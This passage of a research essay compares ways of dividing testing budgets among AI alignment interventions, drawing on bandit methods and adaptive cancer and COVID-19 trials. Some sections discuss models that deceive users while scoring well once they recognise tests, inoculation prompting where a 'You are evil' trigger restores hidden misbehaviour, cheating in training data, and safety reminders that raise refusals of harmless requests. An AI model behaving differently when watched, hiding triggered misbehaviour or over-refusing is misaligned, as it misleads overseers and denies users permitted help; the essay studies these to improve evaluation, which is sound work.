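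Kher and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems, which is closer to comparing interventions. The adapted rule chooses the question most informative about both systems together, and both systems answer it. In a simulation with 50 questions and 25 answers per system, it identified the better system in 84 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for equal division. Choosing questions separately for each system raised this to 92 percent, but part of any measured difference could then come from the systems answering different questions.

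### Prompts, settings and training recipes

Other recent studies do use these methods to choose among options that a developer might deploy, mostly prompts and settings for existing models. A safety instruction is a kind of prompt, so the same methods could be used directly to choose among safety instructions.

*GAAPO* (2025) compared ways of choosing among 50 prompts using 50 test examples. Trying every prompt on every example took 2,500 model calls. Successive halving took about 1,200 and a bandit rule about 1,500, and both still identified good prompts. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) used halving to choose among adapters, which are small, separately trained add-ons that change a model's behaviour. This cut the number of evaluations per adapter by more than half, with similar results.

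*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) extends Weitzman's idea to options that an evaluator can test a little at a time. The aim is to choose one combination of model, prompt and other settings. Each combination gets an index, which works like a reservation price for another batch of questions. The evaluator tests the combination with the highest index and stops when that combination has already answered the whole benchmark. The method often found a combination almost as good as the best for 1 to 2 percent of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule usually ended the search at 1 to 10 percent of that cost.

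If an evaluator runs out of money earlier, Xie and colleagues recommend choosing the combination with the highest posterior mean minus one standard deviation. The subtraction makes the evaluator less likely to choose a combination because it scored well on only a handful of questions.

Testing in rounds can be a disadvantage when the budget is very small. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for improving prompts, with a budget of 250 model calls for each method. One of them, GEPA, screens many prompts on small batches and then retests the survivors on larger ones. Its initial check could use up the budget, and in 86 percent of runs it returned the prompt it had started with. The paper's own method did so in 13 percent of runs.

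Their method first uses 16 calls to measure how much scores vary from one example to the next. It then chooses a test size, with a minimum of ten examples, that should bring the standard error down to 10 points. It used about 23 examples per prompt on a noisy benchmark and ten on a stable one. Testing on ten examples left time for 11 rounds of rewriting, compared with only four rounds at 25 examples. Across seven benchmarks and five models, the method averaged 63.5 percent, compared with 61.5 for the best competing method and 59.0 for the original prompt.

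These savings would be much smaller for an intervention that needs training. If a training run takes 65 GPU-hours and the evaluation takes one, cutting the evaluation by 98 percent reduces the total compute by only 1.5 percent. To save more, the developer has to avoid or shorten training runs, as halving does. Bandit methods have other uses in alignment, such as choosing which preference questions to ask people (*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2026). That reduces the cost of one training method but doesn't help a developer choose among several.

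A developer also has to decide what "best" means when an intervention has side effects. Xue and colleagues search for every option that no other option beats on all measures. If one intervention reduces deception most and another reduces it slightly less but keeps the model more useful, their method keeps both. This helps avoid dropping a safer option over a small difference on the main benchmark, but keeping more options leaves fewer runs for each.

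### When cheap tests rank interventions wrongly

In the 64-run schedule, every run was a full test, so noise was the only danger in the early rounds. Many researchers instead use halving to reduce the time spent on each test, starting with short training runs and lengthening them for the surviving candidates. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 81 candidates, in which each round keeps a third of them and triples the training time. The whole search takes as much training time as 12 full runs, instead of 81. But the short runs may favour candidates that would not do best in full runs.

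Successive halving can drop candidates that start slowly but would finish well. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, tried to prevent this by predicting each candidate's final score from its progress so far. Their method did about as well as ordinary halving but used more computing, because the predictor needed some complete training runs to learn from. Ordinary halving did better when given the same amount of computing. A developer that had kept the learning curves from earlier experiments could avoid most of the extra computing.

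Small models can also produce the wrong ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 recipes for training data on a model with 125 million parameters and again on one with 1 billion, and the two rankings differed greatly. On the small model, a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, reversed the order of two recipes. One recipe did better with small steps and the other with larger ones, so comparing them at the same settings was unfair.

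When the researchers trained the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the rank correlation between the two sizes rose above 0.95. This may not work for alignment interventions, since such a low learning rate might change a model's behaviour too little to measure. More generally, it is worth tuning the settings for each intervention at least roughly before dropping it.

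Other evidence is more favourable to small models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data usually affected small and large models in similar ways, even when the small models used 175 times less computing power. Only the smallest models, 370 times smaller, tended to predict the effects on large models poorly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that many effects of changes to training data were detectable in small models but grew with size, while mathematical reasoning appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters. Small models can therefore miss an effect as well as rank effects wrongly.

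Safety interventions can become more or less effective as models improve. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) added safety instructions to the prompts of six models. DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker model, gained 5.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) found, by contrast, that safety reminders inserted into a model's reasoning helped larger models more. In one test, the reminders also raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.4 to 19.2 percent, so measuring only the safety gain would overstate their benefit.

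Suppose a developer compares two interventions, a safety instruction and a reminder. On a small model, the instruction reduces harmful actions by 6 points and the reminder by 2. On the large model the developer will release, the instruction does nothing and the reminder reduces harmful actions by 5 points. Each run has 3 points of noise.

The instruction scores higher on the small model 83 percent of the time with one run each, and more than 99.9 percent of the time with 15 runs each. But it does not improve the released model, so the extra runs make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

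Suppose a run on the large model costs as much as four runs on the small one. For the same total cost, the developer could use the small model for the first two rounds of the 64-run schedule and then give the four remaining interventions two runs each on the large model. If the instruction and the reminder are both among those four, the reminder scores higher on the large model 95 percent of the time, so two runs each on the large model are much better here than 15 on the small one.

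The reminder still has to survive two rounds of testing on the small model, which understates its effect. It probably won't if the other interventions reduce harmful actions by 3 or 4 points on that model. The developer could reserve a place among the four for the best intervention of each kind, such as instructions, reminders, training data and reward schemes. Then a test that may underestimate one kind of intervention can't eliminate every intervention of that kind.

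Hyperband, an extension of successive halving, is another safeguard. It runs several halving schedules, some with many candidates and very short first tests, and others with a few candidates and nearly full-length first tests. If the short tests are misleading, the schedules with longer tests can still find a good option. However, each schedule gets only part of the budget.

A developer that has tested past interventions on both the small and the large model can use those results to decide which safeguard it needs. It can apply the first cut to the small-model scores and count how often the cut would have removed the intervention that did best on the large model. If that happened in one search out of 20, the small model is good enough for the first round. If it happened in one out of three, the developer should keep more than half of the interventions after that round, or start with fewer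 interventions and test them all on the large model.

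## I-SPY 2: a cancer trial that changes as results arrive

Medical researchers also have to divide a limited number of tests among many options. Some use adaptive trials, which follow rules fixed in advance to change how patients are assigned, which treatments are tested or how long the trial runs. The statistician Donald Berry designed one of the best known, I-SPY 2, which ran in the United States from 2010 to 2022. Its investigators compared several breast-cancer drugs at once, assigned more patients to the drugs that were doing well and predicted which ones would succeed in a larger trial. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, reports that nine of the 23 treatments graduated to the next stage and four of those nine have since received marketing approval.

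### One control group and eight tumour types

The patients were women with stage II or III breast cancer who had chemotherapy before surgery. A control group received the standard treatment, and the other patients received an experimental drug, usually in addition to it. The main outcome was a complete response, meaning no cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. This is a proxy for long-term survival that is available after about six months instead of several years.

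*Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer* (Rugo, Olopade and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial's rules. The investigators divided tumours into eight types using three markers: hormone receptors, the protein HER2, and a 70-gene test called MammaPrint. They also named ten groups in advance, such as "all HER2-positive tumours", and judged each drug on those groups alone. If they had searched for a favourable group afterwards, they would probably have found one by luck. With ten separate groups and a 5 percent false-positive rate in each, a useless drug has a 40 percent chance of appearing to work in at least one. I-SPY 2's groups overlapped, which lowers that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

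The control group received 20 percent of new patients. Within each tumour type, the drugs shared the other 80 percent in proportion to each drug's current chance of beating the standard treatment. Thompson sampling would instead use each drug's chance of being the best. Under I-SPY 2's rule, two drugs that almost certainly beat the standard treatment get nearly equal shares even if one is better, which suits a trial meant to find every useful drug.

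The following example uses invented numbers. Three drugs each start with a 50 percent chance of beating the standard treatment, so each gets a third of the 80 percent. Six patients with one tumour type then complete each treatment. If every response rate was equally likely at the start, the update is:

| Treatment | Complete responses | Chance of beating standard | Old share of new patients | New share |
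|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 of 6 | – | 20% | 20% |
| Drug A | 4 of 6 | 86% | 27% | 42% |
| Drug B | 2 of 6 | 50% | 27% | 24% |
| Drug C | 1 of 6 | 28% | 27% | 14% |

Drug A's new share is 80 × 86/(86 + 50 + 28), or 42 percent. Drug C still gets some patients, because six results are weak evidence against it.

Berry's team updated the real odds every month. Their model used results from tumour types that shared a marker, so a response in one type slightly changed the odds in others. For patients still waiting for surgery, the model estimated the chance of a complete response from the change in tumour size on MRI scans.

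### Graduating or dropping a drug

A drug stopped receiving patients when it met one of these conditions:

- Graduation: in at least one of the ten groups, the drug had an 85 percent predicted chance of success in a later trial with 300 patients.
- Futility: the predicted chance was below 10 percent in all ten groups.
- Maximum size: 120 patients had received the drug.

To predict the chance of success, the statisticians calculated how often a 300-patient trial would succeed at each possible effect, then averaged over the current probabilities of those effects. Suppose 26 percent of patients respond to the standard treatment. A drug has a 70 percent chance of raising that by 25 points, a 20 percent chance of raising it by 10 points and a 10 percent chance of doing nothing. (These numbers are invented too.) The later trial would succeed about 99.6, 47 and 2.5 percent of the time in those three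 cases, so the predicted chance is

0.7 × 0.996 + 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.025 ≈ 0.79

This drug has a 90 percent chance of being better than the standard treatment, but it doesn't graduate, because a 300-patient trial could easily miss a 10-point benefit.

### Neratinib and veliparib–carboplatin

Two of the graduates were neratinib, which blocks HER2 and related proteins, and a combination of veliparib and carboplatin. Carboplatin is an older chemotherapy drug, and veliparib makes it harder for cancer cells to repair their DNA. *Adaptive Randomization of Neratinib in Early Breast Cancer* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports the neratinib results, and Rugo and colleagues report those for the combination.

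| | Neratinib | Veliparib–carboplatin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug / control | 115 / 78 | 72 / 44 |
| Tumour type in which it graduated | HER2-positive, no hormone receptors | Triple-negative (neither HER2 nor hormone receptors) |
| Complete responses in that type, drug / control | 56% / 33% | 51% / 26% |
| Chance of beating control | 95% | 99% |
| Predicted chance of later success | 79% | 88% |

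The patient numbers cover all the tumour types in which the investigators tried each treatment. The response rates come from smaller groups, so they are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for neratinib's rate ran from 37 to 73 percent. Neratinib graduated when its predicted chance reached 85 percent, while some of its patients were still awaiting surgery. That chance fell to 79 percent once the last results were in.

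Both treatments graduated only because the trial divided patients by tumour type. Their overall results would not have been enough. Neratinib's predicted chance of later success was 48 percent across all tumour types. The combination's was 53 percent across all HER2-negative tumours, and it seemed to do nothing for those with hormone receptors.

Rugo and colleagues could not tell how much veliparib and carboplatin had each contributed, because every patient on the combination received both. A later trial, BrighTNess, made it possible to separate veliparib's effect from carboplatin's. According to *Inclusion of Platinum Agents in Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Regimens for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, 316 of its 634 patients, all with triple-negative cancer, received both drugs, 160 received carboplatin without veliparib, and 158 received neither. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy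 and in Combination* reports a complete response rate of 53 percent with both drugs and 58 percent with carboplatin alone. It also reports that veliparib did not delay the cancer's return.

So the improvement came from carboplatin, at least at the veliparib dose used in these trials. This is consistent with two other trials that Rugo and colleagues describe, in which adding carboplatin without veliparib raised the response rate from 37 to 53 percent and from 41 to 54 percent.

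I-SPY 2's prediction about neratinib is harder to check. By the time of the planned follow-up trial, standard care for HER2-positive cancer included a second HER2 drug, so the investigators had to redesign the trial. Regulators approved neratinib based on ExteNET, a trial that tested a year of the drug after patients' main treatment. I-SPY 2 tested a different use, so the approval is weak evidence that its prediction was right.

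### The dispute over shifting odds

Berry argues that a trial should treat its own patients as well as possible, and that shifting the odds of assignment does this. In I-SPY 2, 37 percent of all neratinib patients had a complete response. Berry estimates that 27 percent would have if the investigators had assigned neratinib equally across tumour types. Some of that 10-point difference may arise because certain tumours respond more easily to any chemotherapy, and shifting the odds doesn't change that. But Berry thinks the full benefit was larger, because most patients steered away from neratinib received another experimental drug.

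Many statisticians still advise against shifting the odds. One reason is drift, a gradual change in the patients or their care. Suppose a useless drug and a control treatment each get 50 of the first 100 patients, and 20 percent of each group responds. The next 100 patients are healthier, and 40 percent respond on either treatment. If early luck has shifted the odds so that the drug gets 80 of them, its overall response rate is 42 out of 130, or 32 percent. The control's is 18 out of 70, or 26 percent. The drug looks better only because a larger share of its patients came from the healthier group.

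*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence on this and other objections. In one simulation of a useless drug, a rule that strongly favoured the leading treatment gave false positives 5 percent of the time without drift, but nearly 25 percent of the time when response rates rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. A milder rule kept the false positive rate close to 5 percent with or without drift. Statisticians can also compare only patients who joined at about the same time, though the trial then usually needs more patients. I-SPY 2 kept the control group's share fixed, and its model adjusted older control results for changes over time.

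Critics also say that shifting the odds reduces a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, because too few patients get the weaker treatment. Korn and Freidlin argued this in 2011 and concluded that patients gained little or nothing. Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, publish a reply written at the time. Its objection is that Korn and Freidlin had tested only one rule. The table gives the number of patients needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, with the expected number of treatment failures in brackets.

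| Response rates, control / drug | Equal odds | Korn and Freidlin's rule | Rule in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 35% | 219 (159) | 218 (152) | 210 (150) |
| 30% / 60% | 68 (37) | 70 (35) | 66 (35) |
| 40% / 65% | 97 (46) | 102 (44) | 93 (43) |

The reply shows that shifting the odds doesn't have to reduce power, but the savings are small. With two treatments, having a large enough trial matters much more than which of these rules it uses.

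Shifting assignments during a trial can also send more patients to the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients and two treatments, with response rates of 25 and 35 percent. Thompson sampling assigned at least 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one about 14 percent of the time. This happened 7 percent of the time with simple coin tosses, and 1 percent or less with several more cautious rules.

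The last main objection is that the hot stove effect biases the estimates, since a drug that starts badly gets few further patients. Without early stopping, the bias in a drug's measured response rate is

bias = −Cov(N, r)/E(N)

where N is the number of patients on the drug, r is the measured rate, Cov is the covariance and E is the average. Suppose a drug is equally likely to finish with 20 patients and a measured rate of 44 percent, or with 60 patients and 52 percent. The covariance is 0.8 and the average N is 40, so the bias is −2 points. The measured rate averages 48 percent when the true rate is 50.

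The defenders reply that this bias is usually small under mild rules and that statisticians can correct it. Robertson and colleagues also quote critics who found in their own simulations that most of the bias came from stopping early, so fixed odds would not have removed that part.

Shifting the odds of assignment as results arrive is easier to justify when many treatments share a control group. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a 2025 guide, suggests assigning a relatively large, fixed share of patients to the control and shifting the odds among the other treatments. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a 2026 editorial by Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues with the same title as the 2023 review, cites a survey of 65 completed trials that found a 22 percent reduction in the number of patients needed. But 71 percent of the trials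 did not clearly report how they had carried out the method, so it is hard to check where the reduction came from.

### RECOVERY and fixed odds

The British researchers who ran RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, kept the assignment odds fixed and changed the list of treatments instead. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the trial opened on 19 March 2020 and had enrolled 11,303 patients by 8 June. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes how the researchers replaced interferon beta, which was in an early plan, with azithromycin. They later closed arms that had produced a result and added treatments such as tocilizumab and aspirin.

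Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, had strong public support, and many doctors were already using it. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that RECOVERY found the drug did not help and was probably harmful. Expectations for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, were much lower. In early 2020 the World Health Organization advised doctors not to give steroids routinely for viral pneumonia outside clinical trials.

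*Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* records that 2,104 patients received dexamethasone and 4,321 received usual care alone. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* reports that the risk of death within 28 days fell by 36 percent among patients on ventilators and by 18 percent among those receiving only oxygen. The researchers announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, eleven days after the hydroxychloroquine result. Anyone choosing between the two drugs by reputation in March would probably have chosen the wrong one.

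Fixed odds suited RECOVERY because hospital care and the mix of patients were changing quickly. Each week's new patients joined the drug and control groups in the same proportions, so these changes affected both groups. Shifting the odds would also have had little time to help, because the main outcome took 28 days to observe and the first 11,303 patients joined in less than 12 weeks.

### A shared control for alignment tests

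An alignment team can copy the shared control group directly by comparing every intervention with the same untreated model. Suppose it has nine interventions and 36 training runs, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each intervention has its own control, every group gets two runs, and each measured effect has a standard error of 3 × √(1/2 + 1/2), or 3 points. If the untreated model gets nine runs and each intervention gets three, the standard error is

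3 × √(1/9 + 1/3) = 2 points

The team would need 81 runs to be as accurate with separate controls. In general, when k interventions share a control and all results are equally noisy, the control should get √k times as many runs as each intervention. RECOVERY began with four drugs, and its usual-care group was about twice the size of its dexamethasone group, which is close to this ratio.

Sharing a control also means that if the untreated model happens to score 1 point too low, all nine interventions look 1 point better than they are. This doesn't change their ranking, but it could lead the team to deploy a useless intervention, so it is worth repeating the control runs before deployment.

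Model families can take the place of tumour types. If an intervention reduces deception by 6 points in one family and does nothing in three others, the average reduction is only 1.5 points, and the team might drop it. Before seeing any results, the team should name the families and combinations of families it will judge, as the I-SPY 2 investigators did with tumour types. It can also start by testing two promising interventions together. If the pair works, it should test each part separately before training both into a large model, because one part may add nothing, as happened with veliparib.

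### Graduation and stopping rules

A team can use small-model results to predict whether an intervention would pass a test on a large model. Suppose the team forecasts a 4-point gain, with a standard deviation of 2 points that includes doubt about whether small-model results carry over. The intervention passes if its measured gain is at least two standard errors above zero. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team does four runs with the intervention and four without, the chance of passing is only 47 percent, even though there is a 98 percent chance that the intervention helps. With 16 runs of each kind, the chance of passing rises to 80 percent. A low predicted chance of passing can therefore mean that the planned test is too small.

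I-SPY 2's 85 percent threshold would often be too strict for alignment. It kept drugs with uncertain prospects out of expensive trials, but it didn't depend on how valuable a success would be. The team could keep I-SPY 2's method of prediction but use the threshold from Weitzman's rule for ideas that either work or fail, which is the cost of the test divided by the value of success.

The team should write down its stopping rules before the first run. If it applies a 5 percent significance test to a useless intervention after each of five equal batches of runs, the chance of at least one false success is about 14 percent. In a small-model stage, the team might give each intervention three runs per family, drop it if its predicted chance of success is below the threshold in every family, and otherwise stop after at most eight runs per family.

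Such rules can save a lot of testing. Berry describes a trial that tested whether the drug capecitabine could replace standard chemotherapy for older breast-cancer patients. The US National Cancer Institute insisted on 1,800 patients. Berry agreed to that as a maximum, with a first check at 600. Enrolment would stop if further follow-up of the patients already in the trial had at least an 80 percent chance of settling the question. It stopped with 633 patients, and 16 months later it was clear that capecitabine could not replace the standard treatment.

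Slow results make early stopping less useful. In ASTIN, a stroke trial that Berry also designed, the rules did not allow the investigators to abandon the trial until 500 patients had 90-day results. By then 966 patients had joined, although the data had begun to suggest much earlier that the drug didn't work. Similarly, a team that starts 16 three-day training runs at once can't use the results of some runs to decide whether to start the others.

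### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A cancer patient can't go back and try a different first treatment, but a developer can train copies of one starting model with and without an intervention. The developer can also rerun the untreated model whenever its software or benchmarks change, so it doesn't need a statistical model of drift. Berry's main reason for shifting the odds doesn't apply, because there are no patients to protect. The developer should shift runs only when that helps it choose better among interventions. Successive halving and the top-two rule both shift runs for this purpose.

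Models also change faster than medical care. Neratinib's investigators had to redesign one follow-up trial because the standard treatment had improved, whereas a developer may replace its untreated model several times a year. The new model may already include the last round's best interventions, leaving less for the next ones to improve. Old control runs can't replace control runs on the new model, but the developer can still use old results in its priors, with a wider spread. It should retest any graduate on the new model before deployment, since an intervention can lose its effect on a stronger model, as the safety instructions in *GuardianAgentBench* did.

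A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a tumour responds to a drug in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Suppose an untreated model deceives users 20 percent of the time, both in tests and in ordinary use. An intervention lowers the rate to 5 percent in tests but leaves it at 20 percent in ordinary use, because the model has learned to recognise the tests. The comparison with the shared control then shows a 15-point gain that is absent in ordinary use, and extra runs won't correct the error. Shifting the odds towards interventions that test well makes this worse, since more runs go to whichever one best teaches a model to recognise tests. Before an intervention graduates, the developer should repeat the comparison on tasks that closely resemble real use. If the gain is much smaller there, the developer should base its prediction on the smaller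 figure.

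## Unfamiliar ideas: how biased forecasts keep them from being tested

An adaptive trial can correct a poor forecast only for the treatments it includes. If reviewers mark an idea down because it is unfamiliar, it may never get a first test, and then no result can prove them wrong. Some of the best evidence on how reviewers treat such ideas comes from medicine. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school.

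The competition asked for research ideas on hormone-related diseases and drew 150 proposals, each by a single author. The 142 reviewers came from the school's faculty, and about two-thirds of them had never published on these diseases. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, without knowing who wrote them or how others had scored them. The 12 proposals with the highest average scores won $2,500 each.

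The researchers measured novelty with the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords, which make about 66 pairs. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science papers. They also compared each proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's papers to measure how close the reviewer was to the subject.

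| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Reviewer outside the disease field, compared with one inside it | +0.37 |
| Most distant reviewer, compared with the closest | +0.86 to +1.10 |
| Most novel proposal, compared with the least novel | −2.67 |

Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so they estimated the novelty penalty from 689 scores after adjusting for the reviewer, the topic, the author's publications and features such as the proposal's length. Without these adjustments, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Most of the penalty came from the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the least novel proposals,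 a little more novelty raised the score.

In an earlier version of the study, Boudreau and colleagues found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty. They think experts misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know. But they had no measure of how good the proposals really were, so they couldn't rule out that the most novel ones were worse on average.

### Plans and finished papers

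Several later studies of grants also found a penalty for novelty. The European Union set up the European Research Council to fund high-risk research. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) found that the council was less likely to fund applicants with a history of highly novel work, even when they had excellent publications. Unsuccessful applicants then did less highly novel research. A penalty can therefore reduce how many unfamiliar ideas people propose, as well as how many get funded. In Research Professional News, researchers who studied a Swiss funder describe a similar pattern, but add that they have not shown whether the panels' decisions were wrong.

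How new an idea is doesn't determine how risky it is, so *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) measured risk and novelty separately in 103,164 funding periods of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The four measures of risk included how far an investigator had moved from earlier work and whether the research produced extreme successes or failures. Depending on the measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. More novel grants, however, had higher renewal rates.

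Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty for risk may be right, but they think two results suggest it is too large. The penalty was steeper for novel research, and among the grants NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the risky ones more often. The patent result is hard to interpret, because risky grants that clear a higher bar for renewal should look better on average even if the bar is set correctly.

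Journals seem to treat novelty differently. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference lists. The average acceptance rate was 32 percent, and the journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. They also favoured manuscripts with mostly conventional references, by 19.9 points. A paper can have both advantages if it makes a few unusual connections within a familiar field.

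One likely reason for the difference is that journal reviewers can see results, while grant panels have to predict them. For a developer, this suggests that bias is most likely before an intervention is first tested, and that results from a cheap proxy test could help an unfamiliar intervention more than a better-written proposal would.

Safety researchers may not penalise novelty, since they tended to prefer the TASTE proposals that AI models rated as more novel. But an AI model wrote all of the proposals, so few may have differed much from familiar work.

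### What a low forecast costs

The reward scheme from the earlier example has a forecast of −2 points and a spread of 6, and its test has 3 points of noise. Suppose the test costs the equivalent of half a point. The table shows what happens if reviewers lower the scheme's forecast because they find it unfamiliar, but leave the spread unchanged.

| Forecast | Chance that the result leads to deployment | Value of the test | Value minus cost |
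|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 35% | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| −4 | 23% | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| −6 | 13% | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| −8 | 7% | 0.16 | −0.34 |

The test is worthwhile only if the forecast is above about −5. If the right forecast is −2, a downward bias of just over 3 points is enough to make the developer skip the test and lose an expected 0.79 points.

Nearly all the harm from this bias comes from not running the test. If the developer runs it anyway with a forecast of −8, they deploy the scheme only if the measured effect is above +2, instead of above +0.5. If the right forecast was −2, this stricter rule lowers the test's value only from 1.29 to 1.24 points.

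Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If reviewers forecast −8 with a spread of 3 instead of 6, the test appears to be worth less than 0.0001 points, so running it looks pointless even if it would use almost none of the budget.

### Where safety researchers work

Research on AI safety is heavily concentrated in a few areas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many full-time staff work in many of them:

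| Area | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by optimising their output) | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering (working out how a model computes its answers) | 100–200 |
| Safeguards that block harmful output from a finished model | More than 100 |
| AI-generated data for alignment training | 50–150 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge or behaviour) | 10–50 |
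| Neglected approaches | 15 |
| Effects of stories about AI in training data | 1–10 |

These figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and some areas overlap. Staff numbers also don't show how many interventions each group tests.

The smallest area in the table includes the *Alignment Pretraining* study by Tice and colleagues, an encouraging result from a handful of people. But one such result doesn't show that the large areas have too many people. Most leading developers use iterative alignment on the models they release, so that area may have a large staff because it is useful. Showing that forecasters undervalue the small areas would require results from a fair sample of the ideas in each.

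### AE Studio and self-other overlap

AE Studio, a consulting business, deliberately concentrates on neglected alignment ideas that seem creative and plausible. It originally planned to use its profits to develop brain–computer interfaces, but expanded its alignment work because it came to expect advanced AI sooner. In *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, it offered small prizes for outside suggestions.

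In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). A longer account, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that the researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues considered promising. They also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio took these two findings together as support for trying neglected approaches.

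The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. Researchers can predict one another's opinions accurately whether or not those opinions are right. And even if the popular approaches are not enough, the neglected ones could be worse.

AE Studio's best-known idea is self-other overlap. The hope is that a model will deceive others less if it represents them internally in much the same way as it represents itself. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes the training:

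1. Run the model on a prompt that refers to the model itself.
2. Run it on a matching prompt that refers to someone else.
3. Measure how much the model's internal activity differs between the two.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the difference smaller.

The training therefore needs no examples of honest answers. The researchers trained three models with five seeds each, then tested every trained version on 250 examples adapted from an existing deception scenario. The examples came from one kind of situation, so the test could not measure whether the training works against other kinds of deception.

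The 15 training runs took about 65 minutes in total, or roughly four minutes each. A test this short can be worth running even if the idea will probably fail.

It isn't clear that anyone had predicted that self-other overlap would fail. In the discussion of AE Studio's programme, one commenter expected it to widen the field usefully, and another warned that some of the proposals involving brain signals could be dangerous. The exchange about self-other overlap mainly concerned how to build it into a model and whether it would also make models more capable. Few people were working on the idea, but that doesn't show that reviewers had rejected it.

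Arb Research lists three outputs for the neglected-approaches programme, including a follow-up by the same lead researcher, *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning*. That is far too few to estimate how often neglected ideas succeed, though AE Studio is still hiring researchers for such work.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting sounds as if it should backfire, because researchers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it will behave better afterwards. They use it when the training data teach something useful and something harmful together, such as programs that solve a problem but sometimes cheat. They put the instruction in the training prompts and remove it before anyone uses the model.

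*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) explains why this could work. Training changes a model only to the extent that its answers differ from what the training rewards. If the instruction already makes the model misbehave, little difference remains, so training does less to make the misbehaviour a habit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of the training answers contain cheating, and that the original model cheats 5 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 75 percent of the time when told to cheat. To match the data, ordinary training has to raise the cheating rate by 75 points, while training with the instruction to cheat has to raise it by only 5. If that 5-point increase carries over fully to ordinary prompts, the model ends up cheating on them 10 percent of the time instead of 80.

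The instruction must not also produce the useful skill, because the model would have little left to learn from the good part of the data. Both effects are easy to measure before training. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to leave less of it afterwards. A developer can therefore test many instructions before training and train with only the best few.

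This proxy test also identifies cases where the method may fail. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rewordings and chose the strongest, which told the model to play a villainous adviser.

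Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards the model showed no emergent misalignment without special instructions, but telling it "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back. Telling it to write insecure code, or even secure code, also brought back some of the behaviour. A developer that tested the model only with ordinary prompts would think that training had removed the behaviour, when it had only made it harder to trigger.

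The method spread quickly. Arb Research gave it its own entry in the 2025 review and listed most of the industry as funders. *Inoculation Adapters*, published in June 2026, builds on it by using adapters.

The history of this method doesn't establish that reviewers would have rejected it as too strange. Both papers on it came out in October 2025, so the idea was closer to other researchers' thinking than it sounds. Only forecasts recorded before the first results could show that experts had expected it to fail.

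### When a low forecast is right

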